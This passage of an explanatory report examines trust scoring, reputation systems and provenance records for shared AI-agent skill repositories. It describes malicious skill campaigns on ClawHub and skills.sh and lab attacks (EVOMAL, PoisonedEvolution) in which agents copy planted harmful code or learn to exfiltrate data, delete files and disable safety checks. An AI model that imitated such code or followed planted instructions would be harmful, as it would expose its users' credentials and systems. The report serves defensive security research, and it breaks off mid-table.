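If the example skill has dependencies with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, its effective score is 0.87 × 0.6 = 0.522. SkillFortify then converts the number into one of four levels. A skill is "unsigned" below 0.25, "signed" from 0.25, "community verified" from 0.5 and "formally verified" from 0.75, so this one is community verified.

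A skill's score decays exponentially when nobody updates it, halving about every 69 days. The example skill drops to "signed" after five days, although nothing about its signature has changed. Even a perfect skill with no dependencies loses the top level after 29 days. Some decay is reasonable for a skill that uses a changing web service, but a finished date function doesn't get worse in a month. Any update also resets the time used to calculate the decay, so an author can prevent the decay with trivial edits.

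Bhardwaj takes the lowest dependency score to avoid double counting. If two dependencies both use the same date function, multiplying down each branch would count that function twice. But the minimum doesn't depend on how many weak dependencies there are, so twenty dependencies at 0.9 lower the score exactly as much as one. If the scores were probabilities of working and the failures were independent, the chance that all twenty work would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12. The minimum would be right only if all the failures coincided, which is the most favourable case. The scores aren't really probabilities, so 0.12 isn't correct either, but the gap between 0.9 and 0.12 shows how much the choice of formula matters.

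A more worrying problem with the weighted average is that good signals can make up for a terrible one. A skill with critical violations gets 0 for behaviour, but if its other three signals are perfect, it still scores 0.7 and counts as community verified, a level that is supposed to mean the skill has passed basic behavioural analysis. An unsigned skill by an anonymous author, with no users, can also reach that level. If its analysis is clean and it has no past incidents, it scores exactly 0.5, provided an empty history counts as a clean one.

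The paper's main theorem about the score is that it is monotonic, meaning that raising any signal never lowers the score. This is true of any weighted sum without negative weights. It would also be true of a score based only on download counts, or of a stricter version that gave zero to every skill with a critical violation. The theorem can't help anyone choose between these versions, because it doesn't show whether high-scoring skills do less harm.

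The experiments don't settle that either. Bhardwaj constructed ten imaginary skills, followed each for 20 steps and confirmed that the program's results matched the theorem. Across 100 random sets of weights, the standard deviation of a skill's score averaged about 13% of its mean, which is enough to move a skill at 0.7 across the boundary at 0.75. The paper tests the scanner on 540 skills labelled malicious or benign, but it doesn't report whether the trust scores distinguish the two groups. The tool currently uses only what it can observe locally, such as the analysis results and the skill's own metadata, so it has less information than the formula suggests.

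### Trust between contributors

An older approach scores the contributors. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a scoring method designed for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers and often got fakes. In a shared repository, each agent could rate contributors by how well their entries had worked.

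Each participant counts its good experiences with every other participant, subtracts the bad ones and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its ratings add up to 1. This stops anyone from gaining influence by handing out enormous ratings. The global scores solve

t = (1 − *a*)Cᵀt + *a*p.

Here t lists each participant's trust score, and C holds the ratings, with one row per rater. Multiplying t by Cᵀ adds up the ratings each participant receives, weighted by how trusted the raters are. The list p contains the participants trusted from the start, and *a* is the share of trust that goes directly to them.

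Suppose only A is trusted from the start and *a* is 0.2. A rates only B, B rates A and C equally, and C rates only A. The equations are then

A = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.5 × B + C),

B = 0.8 × A,

C = 0.8 × 0.5 × B = 0.32 × A.

Substituting the last two into the first gives A = 0.2 + 0.576 × A, so A has about 0.47 of the trust, B has 0.38 and C has 0.15.

Now an attacker adds 1,000 Sybil identities, which are false identities under one party's control. The table shows how much trust they get as a group.

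| Situation | A | B | C | All Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sybils rate only each other, and nobody else rates them | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B also rates one Sybil, equally with A and C | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| The same link from B, with *a* raised to 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

No trust reaches isolated Sybils, however many there are. This protection comes entirely from starting with A. If the system trusted all 1,003 identities equally at the start, the Sybils would hold 99.7% of the trust.

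A single link from B to a Sybil, with the same rating B gives C, leaves the Sybils with five times as much trust as C. C passes its trust back to A, but the Sybils pass theirs around among themselves, so their total grows to 1/*a* times what flows in. Raising *a* reduces this gain, but it also makes the scores depend more on who was trusted at the start. With *a* at 0.5, A holds more than half of all the trust.

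B could create such a link without being careless, by honestly rating a useful function that one of the Sybils contributed. EigenTrust assumes that participants who provide good files also tend to give honest ratings, which is the same inference from B's code to B's judgement.

Kamvar and colleagues tested this weakness in simulations. When 40% of participants were malicious and rated each other highly, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Most of the fakes that remained with EigenTrust came from honest participants' mistakes. The attackers did better when some of them acted as spies, who served only genuine files and gave high ratings to accomplices who served fakes. With spies, they needed about 400 genuine uploads to cause 5,000 fake downloads, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker served a mix of genuine and fake files.

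Attackers can also exploit how EigenTrust treats newcomers. Newcomers start with no trust, so EigenTrust gives them a chance by sending 10% of downloads to participants with a score of zero. An attacker can use up that share by constantly creating new identities. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new identity solve a puzzle that a computer can't, but in a repository whose legitimate contributors are AI agents, this would keep them out too.

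### How much evidence is behind a score?

EigenTrust's scores are relative. B's 0.38 doesn't mean that B's code works 38% of the time, and a contributor whom nobody has tried gets the same zero as one with a terrible record. The beta reputation system, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail published in 2002, separates these cases. It starts from the uniform prior used earlier for runs of passes. After *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the expected reliability is

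(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer with no record and a contributor with 50 successes in 100 both get a trust score of 0.5. But the standard deviation is 0.29 for the newcomer and 0.05 for the other contributor, so a user can tell a lack of evidence from a mediocre record.

Subjective logic, also developed by Jøsang, shows the ignorance directly. It divides an opinion into three parts that add up to 1:

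- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

It also has a rule for second-hand opinions. Suppose all eight of B's past recommendations to D turned out well, so D's belief in B's judgement is 0.8 and its uncertainty is 0.2. B has seen C's function pass all 18 tests, which gives B a belief of 0.9 in the function and an uncertainty of 0.1. D's belief in the function is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is all uncertainty. Every further link turns more belief into uncertainty. Multiplying two ordinary trust scores would also give 0.72, but D couldn't tell whether the missing 0.28 meant bad results or too few results.

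These calculations go wrong if the evidence isn't independent. If ten agents test a function on the same ten invoices and each reports ten passes, counting them as 100 results raises the expected reliability from 0.92 to 0.99, though only ten invoices have been tested. Fake ratings do more damage, since 100 invented successes raise the score of a contributor with five successes in ten from 0.5 to 0.95. Beta reputation therefore needs some way to decide whose reports to count.

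A trust calculation also needs a rule for old evidence. After 100 successes and then ten failures in a row, a contributor still has a score of 0.90. A moving average that gives each new result 15% of the weight would drop from nearly 1 to about 0.20. But ten more successes would raise it to 0.84, so a contributor could repeatedly earn trust and abuse it.

Averages also handle rare, serious harm badly. Kamvar and colleagues give the example of a participant who sends a virus once in every 100 requests and otherwise behaves perfectly. That participant's beta score would be 0.98, and they acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address the problem. They thought it mattered less on the file-sharing networks of the time, where people shared mostly music and video and relatively few programs. It matters more in a code repository, where nearly everything shared is code an agent will run or instructions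 it will follow.

### Popularity for sale

People can cheaply fake the evidence that goes into a score. Sellers offer GitHub stars, for example, in batches, often of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched activity from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. Some accounts starred a single project and did almost nothing else, and groups of others repeatedly starred the same projects within the same short periods.

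A study of GitHub projects of every kind found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run campaigns to get them. At the peak in July 2024, 16.66% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had run such a campaign. The figures don't show how often people buy stars for skills, because the study covers all kinds of projects and its data end before the SKILL.md format existed.

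Some of the suspicions may be wrong, since the researchers couldn't see private information such as IP addresses. But GitHub had deleted 90% of the flagged projects by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, many of the deleted projects offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that most were probably malware.

Fake stars attracted little real attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with a 0.07% increase in real ones the following month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and with slightly fewer real stars after two months. Only 229 of the projects were linked to published software packages, and about 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. People may check other signs before they adopt a project, such as whether anyone is discussing problems or contributing fixes.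 An agent that installs any project with a high enough score wouldn't check these signs unless instructed to.

Fake popularity could substantially raise a skill's SkillFortify score. A skill with 0.5 for provenance, 1 for behaviour, 0 for community and 1 for history scores 0.65. Raising the community signal to 1 with fake users and reviews brings it to 0.85, which makes the skill "formally verified". A sudden burst of suspicious praise ought to lower trust in a skill, but if the system counts it as positive evidence, it can't, because monotonicity means that positive evidence never lowers the score.

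He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from active accounts or from developers who use the project, and ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. This resembles EigenTrust's weighting and would probably stop the crudest campaigns. It would work less well against patient attackers, because the accounts that starred projects as a group stayed active for about as long as ordinary ones.

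### Tests with language-model agents

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on language-model agents. Ten agents, running models from a pool of seven, answered the same questions, and a reputation system weighted each answer. In the attacked runs, three of the ten were malicious, and some of them built up a good reputation before giving wrong answers. The programming tasks asked for new Python code, so the study examined agents as authors but not the reuse of stored entries.

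MiniRep, the paper's own method, also evaluates each current answer before counting it and limits the combined influence of agents that run the same model. The table compares it with the best of the seven other methods in each condition.

| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Attacked: best other method | Attacked: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25% (equal votes) | 66.75% | 54.37% (beta reputation) | 61.95% |
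| Python programming | 79.50% (equal votes) | 77.75% | 77.92% (EigenTrust) | 78.15% |

Without an attack, giving every agent an equal vote beat all the standard reputation systems on both tasks. Reputation became useful only when some agents were malicious. MiniRep's advantage in mathematics is fairly large, but the differences in programming are too small to mean much given 100 tasks and no error margins.

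The EigenTrust result doesn't test transitive trust, because the agents didn't rate each other. Zhang and colleagues instead filled in the same set of ratings on behalf of every agent, using an automatic estimate of answer quality. This makes all the rows of C identical, so the repeated calculation just returns those ratings with a small adjustment. They also trusted all ten agents equally at the start, which removes the protection against Sybils.

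*DRF* (2025), another system for language-model agents, addresses an easier problem. It starts every agent with a reputation of 0.5 and sets a threshold of 0.9. Its agents all run DeepSeek-R1, with prompts that tell them how capable to be. The weak ones give random or wrong solutions, which makes them much easier to identify than an agent whose code fails only on American invoices.

Better tests would need real ratings between agents, and it isn't obvious where to get them. Asking the agents may not work. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' stated trust in each other is a poor guide to the trust implicit in their behaviour. Public feedback may not be much better. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for agent registries, lets users post feedback about agents, but Zhang and colleagues found that the feedback in deployed registries rarely rests on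 interactions anyone can verify. Records of what happened when an agent ran an entry would be more useful, if the repository keeps them.

Code can also be checked by running it. In the programming tasks, every method used a points formula to choose among the submitted programs. A program could earn up to 2 points for passing the examples in the question and up to 1.5 for everything else, including its author's reputation and the support of other agents. A program that passed every example therefore always beat one that passed none, whoever had written them. This may be why the methods scored so similarly on programming, and it suggests that reputation matters most for faults that a repository's tests can't detect.

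## What can a malicious contributor do?

A malicious contributor can steal passwords from anyone whose agent follows a convincing but harmful skill. In experiments, attackers have also got other agents to write harmful entries for them. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has the same authority as the agent using it. A malicious skill can therefore reach the agent's files, command line and logged-in accounts without exploiting a software flaw.

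Suppose an attacker wants to get into B's computer and knows that B needs a function to read invoice dates. The attacker could publish a harmful function that looks like A's, or publish a good one and make it harmful once people rely on it. Attackers have used both methods on public registries. The attacker could also plant harmful code for other agents to imitate, or send misleading records to a system that writes skills from its users' sessions. Researchers have tested both in the laboratory.

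### Lookalike skills on ClawHub

*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), by the security company Koi, describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and a Koi researcher validated every finding.

The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking instructions and offered popular services, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising a video. According to the instructions, the skill needed another program to work, but that program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware was on another website, so the skill folder contained little except a request to install something, which is normal for software.

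Many of the skills had names that suggested something users were likely to trust. Koi counted 28 with names similar to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, and more presented as tools for keeping the user's software up to date. It later also found fake security scanners.

Two skills outside the main campaign worked differently. They contained what looked like working code for searching a prediction market, but a hidden instruction gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. A test that checked only the search results could easily have passed both skills.

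Removing a malicious listing doesn't necessarily stop its publisher. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's official tool. After that listing was removed from ClawHub on 3 February, a variant with a similar name was still available and had nearly 100 installs. This is Snyk's own account, and Snyk is a security company.

### How common are malicious skills?

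The share of malicious skills varies widely between counts. One large audit, cited in *EVOMAL*, confirmed 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 on public marketplaces, or about 0.16%.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 | About 7.7% |
| Audit cited in *EVOMAL* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

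Most of the gap between Koi's first count and the larger audit comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without it, Koi's first count would have been six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the audit's figure. A single attacker can upload hundreds of nearly identical skills in a few days, so the share of malicious listings is a poor guide to how often users install a malicious skill.

Other security groups got different totals for the same period. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* counted 28 malicious skills published from 27 to 29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. Bitdefender, another vendor, estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, according to Unit 42. These companies sell protection against such attacks, and Koi's report promotes its own skill checker, so their figures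 need independent confirmation. The counts also don't separate human-written skills from agent-written ones.

### Skills that turned harmful after people installed them

A skill can also be harmless when it enters a registry and change later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes such a campaign on skills.sh in July 2026. On 2 July, the attacker copied the whole source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub organisation with a very similar name. Paperclip includes its own skills, and the copies were on skills.sh by 5 July. They were still identical to the originals, so a reviewer comparing the two that day would have found nothing wrong.

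The attacker added harmful setup instructions to the skills on 11 July. That day, they reached eighth place on the registry's trending list, with 46,600 installs across six skills. An agent that followed the instructions would download and run a program that collected passwords, access keys and configuration files. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

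The main skill files described legitimate tasks and put the harmful part in a separate setup document, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some skills directed agents to another skill, which directed them to the setup document. Someone who read only the file they were installing could miss the attack.

By the time of the removal, the registry's install counters for this family of skills had passed 1.7 million, according to a security vendor. That total combines installs across several skills, including repeat installs by the same users and installs from before 11 July, so it isn't a count of victims. An agent could also install a skill without opening the setup document. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

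The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills on skills.sh stayed up for three weeks after they turned harmful. One likely reason is that the skills.sh attack was written as setup advice, which is harder to recognise as malware than a program that steals files.

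Most copies do not receive later changes, which in this case would have helped users. A project that copied a Paperclip skill on 6 July was likely to keep the clean version, while an agent that always fetched the latest version would have got the harmful one. However, projects that copied the skill after 11 July were likely to keep the harmful version. Zenity warns that the harmful instructions may survive in other repositories and on users' machines, where the removal had no effect.

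More attacks of this kind may follow. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of reserved but empty package names that attackers could fill later.

### Harmful code that agents imitate

In the registry attacks, the victim's agent had to follow instructions or run code from the attacker's entry. *EVOMAL*, published in August 2026, tested an attack that works even if no agent runs that entry. An agent reads the harmful code as an example and reproduces it in a new entry that it writes itself. D inherited A's day-first assumption in the same way, but here the fault is deliberate.

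The experiment used executable tools written in Python, not SKILL.md folders. The researchers planted eight harmful tools in a library of 232 harmless ones. They gave agents 153 software-repair tasks and asked them to write a new reusable tool for each one. For each task, the agents saw the code of the five stored tools whose descriptions were closest to the task. They couldn't call these tools, so the harmful code could spread only by imitation.

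Each planted tool had a wrapper, a set of ordinary-looking elements that made the harmful code seem like a required part of the file. With the wrapper, six models wrote and stored a new harmful tool on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The number of harmful tools grew from eight to between 39 and 72, depending on the model.

| Model | Copied from harmless versions of the planted tools | Wrote a harmful tool | Change in that rate five rounds after removal |
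|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13.7% | 41.8% | −98% |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 11.8% | 37.3% | −8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4.6% | 36.6% | +97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.0% | 23.5% | +19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.7% | 20.3% | −50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.0% | 20.3% | −97% |

The rate of harmful writing is how often a planted tool is among the five that the agent sees, multiplied by how often the agent then copies it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these were 78.4% and 53.3%, which gives 41.8%. Retrieval was the same for every model because it depended only on the descriptions, so the differences between models came from how often they copied the planted tools they saw.

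An attacker can therefore do better just by changing the descriptions. When the researchers rewrote them to suit one kind of task, without changing the code, the highest rate for any model rose to 86.7%. The test covered only 15 tasks, and the same model had copied from the harmless versions on 46.7% of them.

The wrapper accounts for much of the effect. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro still reproduced the harmful code on 11.1% of tasks, similar to the 13.7% for the harmless versions, so it seems to have copied the harmful code out of a general tendency to copy code. The study tested no other model without the wrapper. The others might well have had lower rates, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most inclined to copy from harmless tools.

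The choice of tasks also raised the numbers. The researchers selected 153 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they involved the kind of tools in the library. Over all 500, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate with the wrapper was 25.8%. But on the selected tasks, just one planted tool among 232 harmless ones was enough for a rate of 19.6%.

The copied code usually ran too, but only inside a sealed test environment with fake passwords, where it could contact nothing except a server on the same machine.

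### What happens when the planted entries are gone?

Removing the planted tools didn't always stop the spread, because harmful tools that the agents had written themselves were still in the library. To test this, the researchers had each model work through the same 153 tasks repeatedly. After each round, they replaced half of the tools that the attacker hadn't planted with tools the model had just written. They removed the attacker's eight tools after the first round.

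The infection persisted in three of the six models. The share of tasks on which Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote harmful tools rose from about a third to 68% by the fifth round after the removal. The rate rose slightly for Gemma-4-31B and stayed about the same for Devstral-Small-2. It fell by half for GPT-OSS-120B and almost to zero for MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been the most likely to copy, but its harmful tools were so specialised that, after the removal, the search never returned one in 765 opportunities. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B wrote more general tools, which appeared in about 65% of later searches.

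*EVOMAL* explains the pattern with a reproduction number, which epidemiologists use to work out whether a disease will spread. Here it is the average number of new harmful entries that each existing one produces in a round:

retrievals per copy × chance of reproduction per retrieval × share of new copies that enter the library.

Suppose agents retrieve each copy four times, reproduce its code 30% of the time, and keep every new entry. Each copy then produces 4 × 0.30 = 1.2 new ones, so 100 copies would lead to 120 new ones in the first round and about 249 in the fifth. If agents reproduce the code only 6.7% of the time, each copy produces about 0.27 new ones, and the same 100 copies would lead to about 27 in the first round, seven in the second, and two in the third.

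Malicious code keeps spreading only if each copy leads to more than one new copy on average. When the rate is just above one, a small change can be enough to stop the spread. If each copy leads to 1.2 new ones and the repository catches a fifth of those before any agent can retrieve them, the rate falls to 0.96 and the code slowly dies out.

Chance also matters when there are few copies. If the four retrievals are independent and each copy has an average of 1.2 successors, a line that starts from a single copy still has about a 60% chance of eventually dying out. If an attacker plants eight entries, the chance that all their lines die out is less than 2%. An attacker therefore gains a lot from planting several entries, even though one might be enough.

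The formula explains the threshold better than it predicts how a particular model will behave. *EVOMAL* estimated a reproduction number above one for all six models, including 5.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose harmful tools almost disappeared. The estimates were based on how often each new tool was retrieved when it was added alone to the original library. In the growing library, harmful tools competed with each other and with the model's other new tools for the same five places.

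The experiment's conditions also favoured the infection. The tasks were the same in every round, so a tool that was relevant once stayed relevant, and each round replaced half of the library. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro replaced only a quarter of the library per round, its infection rate never rose above the starting level, even with the planted tools left in place. A public registry with hundreds of thousands of skills probably changes much more slowly relative to its size.

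### A warning and a quarantine

*EVOMAL* proposes two defences, and each one lowers a different part of the reproduction number.

One defense is to add a short warning to the agent's standing instructions that retrieved code may falsely present some parts as mandatory, along with an instruction to copy only what the task needs. Across the six models and two sets of tasks, this lowered the rate at which agents wrote harmful code to at most 1.8%, and none of that code ran. The highest rate in any variation of the attack was 6.7%, or one task in 15. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

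The exact advice matters, because two vaguer warnings to be careful only lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate from 41.8% to 30.1% and 31.4%. Liu and colleagues found a similarly modest effect when they tested a general reminder about unsafe tools. The specific warning also worked against several rewritten versions of the attack, but it's unclear whether it would stop an attack designed by someone who had read it. Every operator using a shared repository would need to add the warning, because an agent without it could keep producing harmful entries for other agents to find.

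The other defence is a signed quarantine. New entries written by agents go into a separate area that the search can't reach. A curator reviews them, signs the good ones and moves those into the searchable library. *EVOMAL* proves mathematically that agent-written copies can then hardly ever cause further copies, provided that agents can't forge the signature or read the quarantined entries some other way, and that nobody moves a harmful entry into the library. The researchers didn't measure the quarantine in use.

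The quarantine can't stop agents from copying a harmful entry that the curator has already approved. It only stops those copies from leading to further copies. It also comes too late to prevent harm while the agent is working, because the agent runs its new tool before storing it.

The bigger drawback is that agents can't use each other's new work until someone has reviewed it. A single round of this experiment could produce up to 153 new tools. A curator with that many to review might start to skim, and the guarantee would then depend on how many harmful entries the curator missed.

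### Misleading experience instead of harmful code

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PoisonedEvolution, an attack on systems such as SkillClaw that learn from records of agents' work. The attacker contributes no code or skills, only records of ordinary tasks in which a harmful step appears to have helped. The evolver, the agent that edits SkillClaw's skills, may then treat the step as good practice and add it to a skill that every user receives.

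Chen and colleagues tested four harmful behaviours: sending out confidential data, deleting source files, getting software from the attacker's source, and switching off safety checks. In each trial, they gave the evolver 30 records of spreadsheet work, three of which were hostile. They ran 25 trials for each behaviour with each of six models as the evolver. The target behaviour entered the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%), ranging from 70 out of 100 with GPT-5.4 to 100 out of 100 with two other models.

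The same attack on Trace2Skill, which analyses successes and failures separately before combining the lessons, planted the behaviour in the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). The hostile records on this system described failures and presented the missing harmful step as the cause, which made some behaviours much harder to plant. Switching off safety checks entered the skill as a behaviour in 146 of 150 trials on SkillClaw but in only 28 of 150 on Trace2Skill, probably because it doesn't look like a plausible fix for a failed spreadsheet.

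These rates are high, but Chen and colleagues only looked for the behaviour in the text the evolver wrote for the updated skill and never executed the skill. They also switched off SkillClaw's two optional quality checks, which judge the incoming sessions and test each new skill before publication. In SkillClaw's own test, the second check rejected new skill text more often than it accepted it, so turning the checks off could have changed the results a lot.

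Still, the checks mainly test whether a skill is useful, and a skill can be both useful and harmful. An agent with one poisoned skill solved 20 of 100 spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 when it had no skill. This small difference doesn't prove that the skill helped, but the skill might still have passed a usefulness check.

*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect on agents' answers instead and found that PoisonedEvolution's success rate ranged from about 7% to 94%, depending on the task and system.

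### Why a few hostile records are enough

The attack depends more on repetition than on the share of hostile records. A smaller series of trials on SkillClaw varied both.

| Hostile records | All records | Trials in which the behaviour entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

An evolver should learn from behaviour that recurs and ignore behaviour that happened only once, since it may have been an accident. Three hostile records look like a recurring lesson even among 97 genuine ones, because the genuine records concern other details of the work and don't contradict it. The hostile behaviour entered the skill in all 25 trials when it seemed to explain the success, but in only 8 of 25 when it appeared at a single point with no link to the result.

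An attacker might not need false accounts to reach these numbers. In a group of eight equally active users, like the one in SkillClaw's own test, each user supplies 12.5% of the records, more than the 10% in the main experiment.

Chen and colleagues tried a defence that checks where the evidence for a new pattern comes from. To enter a skill, a pattern needs support from at least three users and three distinct groups of records. No single source can supply most of the evidence, and records with very similar wording count against the pattern. The defence reduced the number of successful single-source attempts from 25 of 25 to 0 of 25. It also accepted the one genuine pattern in the test, which had support from five varied sessions.

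This pilot included only one genuine pattern, which is too few to estimate how often the rule would reject good lessons. It also assumed that the system already had the records grouped correctly. An attacker with several Sybil identities could also write more varied records to make them look independent.

Requiring three sources could also exclude knowledge that only one user has. If B is the only member of the group with American suppliers, all the evidence against A's date function comes from B, and the system would keep the faulty function until two more users had the same problem.

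### What the laboratory attacks leave open

Neither *EVOMAL* nor PoisonedEvolution demonstrates its attack in a working public repository. The reports on ClawHub and skills.sh describe harmful material that attackers published themselves, and they don't document agents writing new harmful entries by imitation.

That kind of spread would require agents to read other contributors' code, write new entries based on it, and store them where others would find them. Publishing to a registry such as ClawHub is a separate step, so someone has a chance to stop a bad entry. A company library that automatically saves every agent's tools would be closer to the conditions in *EVOMAL*.

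PoisonedEvolution could also become self-sustaining. Once a skill contains a harmful step, agents that follow it will produce genuine records of successful tasks that include the step. The next update could treat these records as independent support, and because they would come from many users, they might satisfy the rule about diverse sources. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility, but they stopped after one update and didn't measure it.

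*EVOMAL* also did not test groups of agents that run on different models. In each run, the same model wrote all the new tools and read them later. In a shared repository, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which copies code readily, could find tools written by Qwen3-Coder-Next, which come up often in searches. Harmful code might then spread further than it did in runs with either model alone.

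## Can anyone tell where a piece of code came from?

People can usually tell where a piece of code came from only if somebody recorded its origin at the time. A project's history often shows when a copy arrived and which other projects already had it, but rarely who wrote the original or what an agent had read before writing the code.

### A record for each agent

A useful record would name the operator (the person or organisation running the agent), the model and its version, and the harness. It would also list the task, the material the agent read, the parent entries it called, copied or imitated, the tests it ran, the licence and any later edits.

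The table gives such records for the invoice example, with invented details. B has no date function of its own, so its record describes the bookkeeping program that calls A's.

| Field | A's date function | B's bookkeeping program | C's edited copy | D's delivery-note function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | British wholesaler | Importer | Accounting firm | Haulage company |
| Model | M, March release | N, May release | M, March release | M, June release |
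| Harness | H1 | H2 | H1 | H3 |
| Task | Read invoice dates | Keep the accounts | Accept dots and two-digit years | Read delivery dates |
| Material read | A's own invoices | A's description | A's code | A's code and four other entries |
| Parent | None | A, version 1 (call) | A, version 1 (copy) | A, version 1 (imitation) |
| Tests | 5 British invoices | None of the date function | 12 British invoices | 8 British delivery notes |
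| Licence | Permissive, with credit to A | Private | Permissive, credits A | Not stated |
| Later edits | Version 2 checks the country | None | None | None |

When someone finds the fault in A's first version, they can search for records that name that version as a parent, which returns B's program, C's copy and D's function. Repeating the search for those three finds whatever depends on them, including the program of an accountant who has never heard of A. These entries all need rechecking, though some may be fine. Testing each one with a single month-first date would be enough to check for this fault.

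If model M's March release turns out to write poor date code, the records also identify A and C as the entries to check. They show, too, that nobody has tried any of these entries on an American document.

D's parent field is the hardest to fill in. D read five entries and recorded one of them as the model for the new function, so the record depends on D's account of its own work. Listing all five would be safer, but the ancestry grows quickly. If every entry lists five parents, a new one can have 125 great-grandparents.

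A recall based on everything an agent had read would also include many harmless entries. In the *EVOMAL* experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the planted code in about half of the tasks where the model saw it, so such a recall would have covered nearly two new tools for each harmful one among them. That seems acceptable for stopping malware, but perhaps not for correcting a misread date.

### What current formats record

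Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for marking which lines of a project came from AI. A valid record can contain little more than a time, a file name and a note that AI wrote, for example, lines 1 to 50. It can also name the tool and the model, link to the conversation that produced the code, and store a fingerprint of the lines so that people can find them after the code moves.

The format has no dedicated field for the operator, parent entries, tests, licence or a signature, though a free-form section could hold them. Several coding-tool companies support the draft, including Google Jules, Amp and Cognition, according to Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026).

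Other projects record more of what the agent did:

- *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends W3C PROV, a general standard for describing what produced what, to agents in scientific workflows. It aims to help researchers trace how one agent's error became another agent's input.
- Birkholz and Heldt (2026), in *draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*, combine a record of who produced each piece of code with a replayable record of the session.
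- TRACE is a specification for what Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) describes as a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026.

For skills, the most practical step so far may be "gh skill", a command that GitHub (2026) launched in April. When someone installs a skill with it, the command writes the source repository, the version and a fingerprint of the folder into SKILL.md. If C installs A's skill this way and gives the folder to a colleague, the colleague can still see that it came from A's repository.

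The record of where a skill came from can be lost when C publishes its version. According to GitHub's manual page *gh skill publish* (2026), the command removes the installation data. There may be a good reason for this, since C's users should get their updates from C. But unless C credits A somewhere else, the published skill no longer includes a record that it came from A's.

### What signatures and attestations prove

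Anyone can type a false name into a record. A digital signature makes this harder by using a secret key and a public key. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the file, called a hash, and signs it with the secret key. The hash changes if even one character of the file changes. The recipient computes the hash of the file it received and checks the signature against it with the sender's public key.

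An attestation is a signed statement about how, when or by whom a file was produced or checked. For example, a testing service could sign the statement that the file with a certain hash passed 12 tests on Tuesday. Three systems cover different parts of this:

- in-toto is a framework for signed claims about each step in making software. If the hash of the file that left testing matches the hash of the published file, nobody changed it in between.
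- SLSA (pronounced "salsa") is a specification that sets levels of protection against tampering. Its provenance records state which platform built a piece of software, how, and from what source.
- Sigstore lets people sign with an existing login, such as a GitHub account, so they don't have to look after a secret key for years. Its public log, Rekor, lists signatures, so A could notice one that it never made.

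SLSA's *Build* page explains how protection varies between levels. At level 1, a provenance record exists but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At level 2, a hosted build platform signs the record. At level 3, the platform must also keep its signing secrets away from the steps that users control, so most attackers couldn't forge a record.

| Evidence about A's function | What it can show | What it leaves open |
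|---|---|---|
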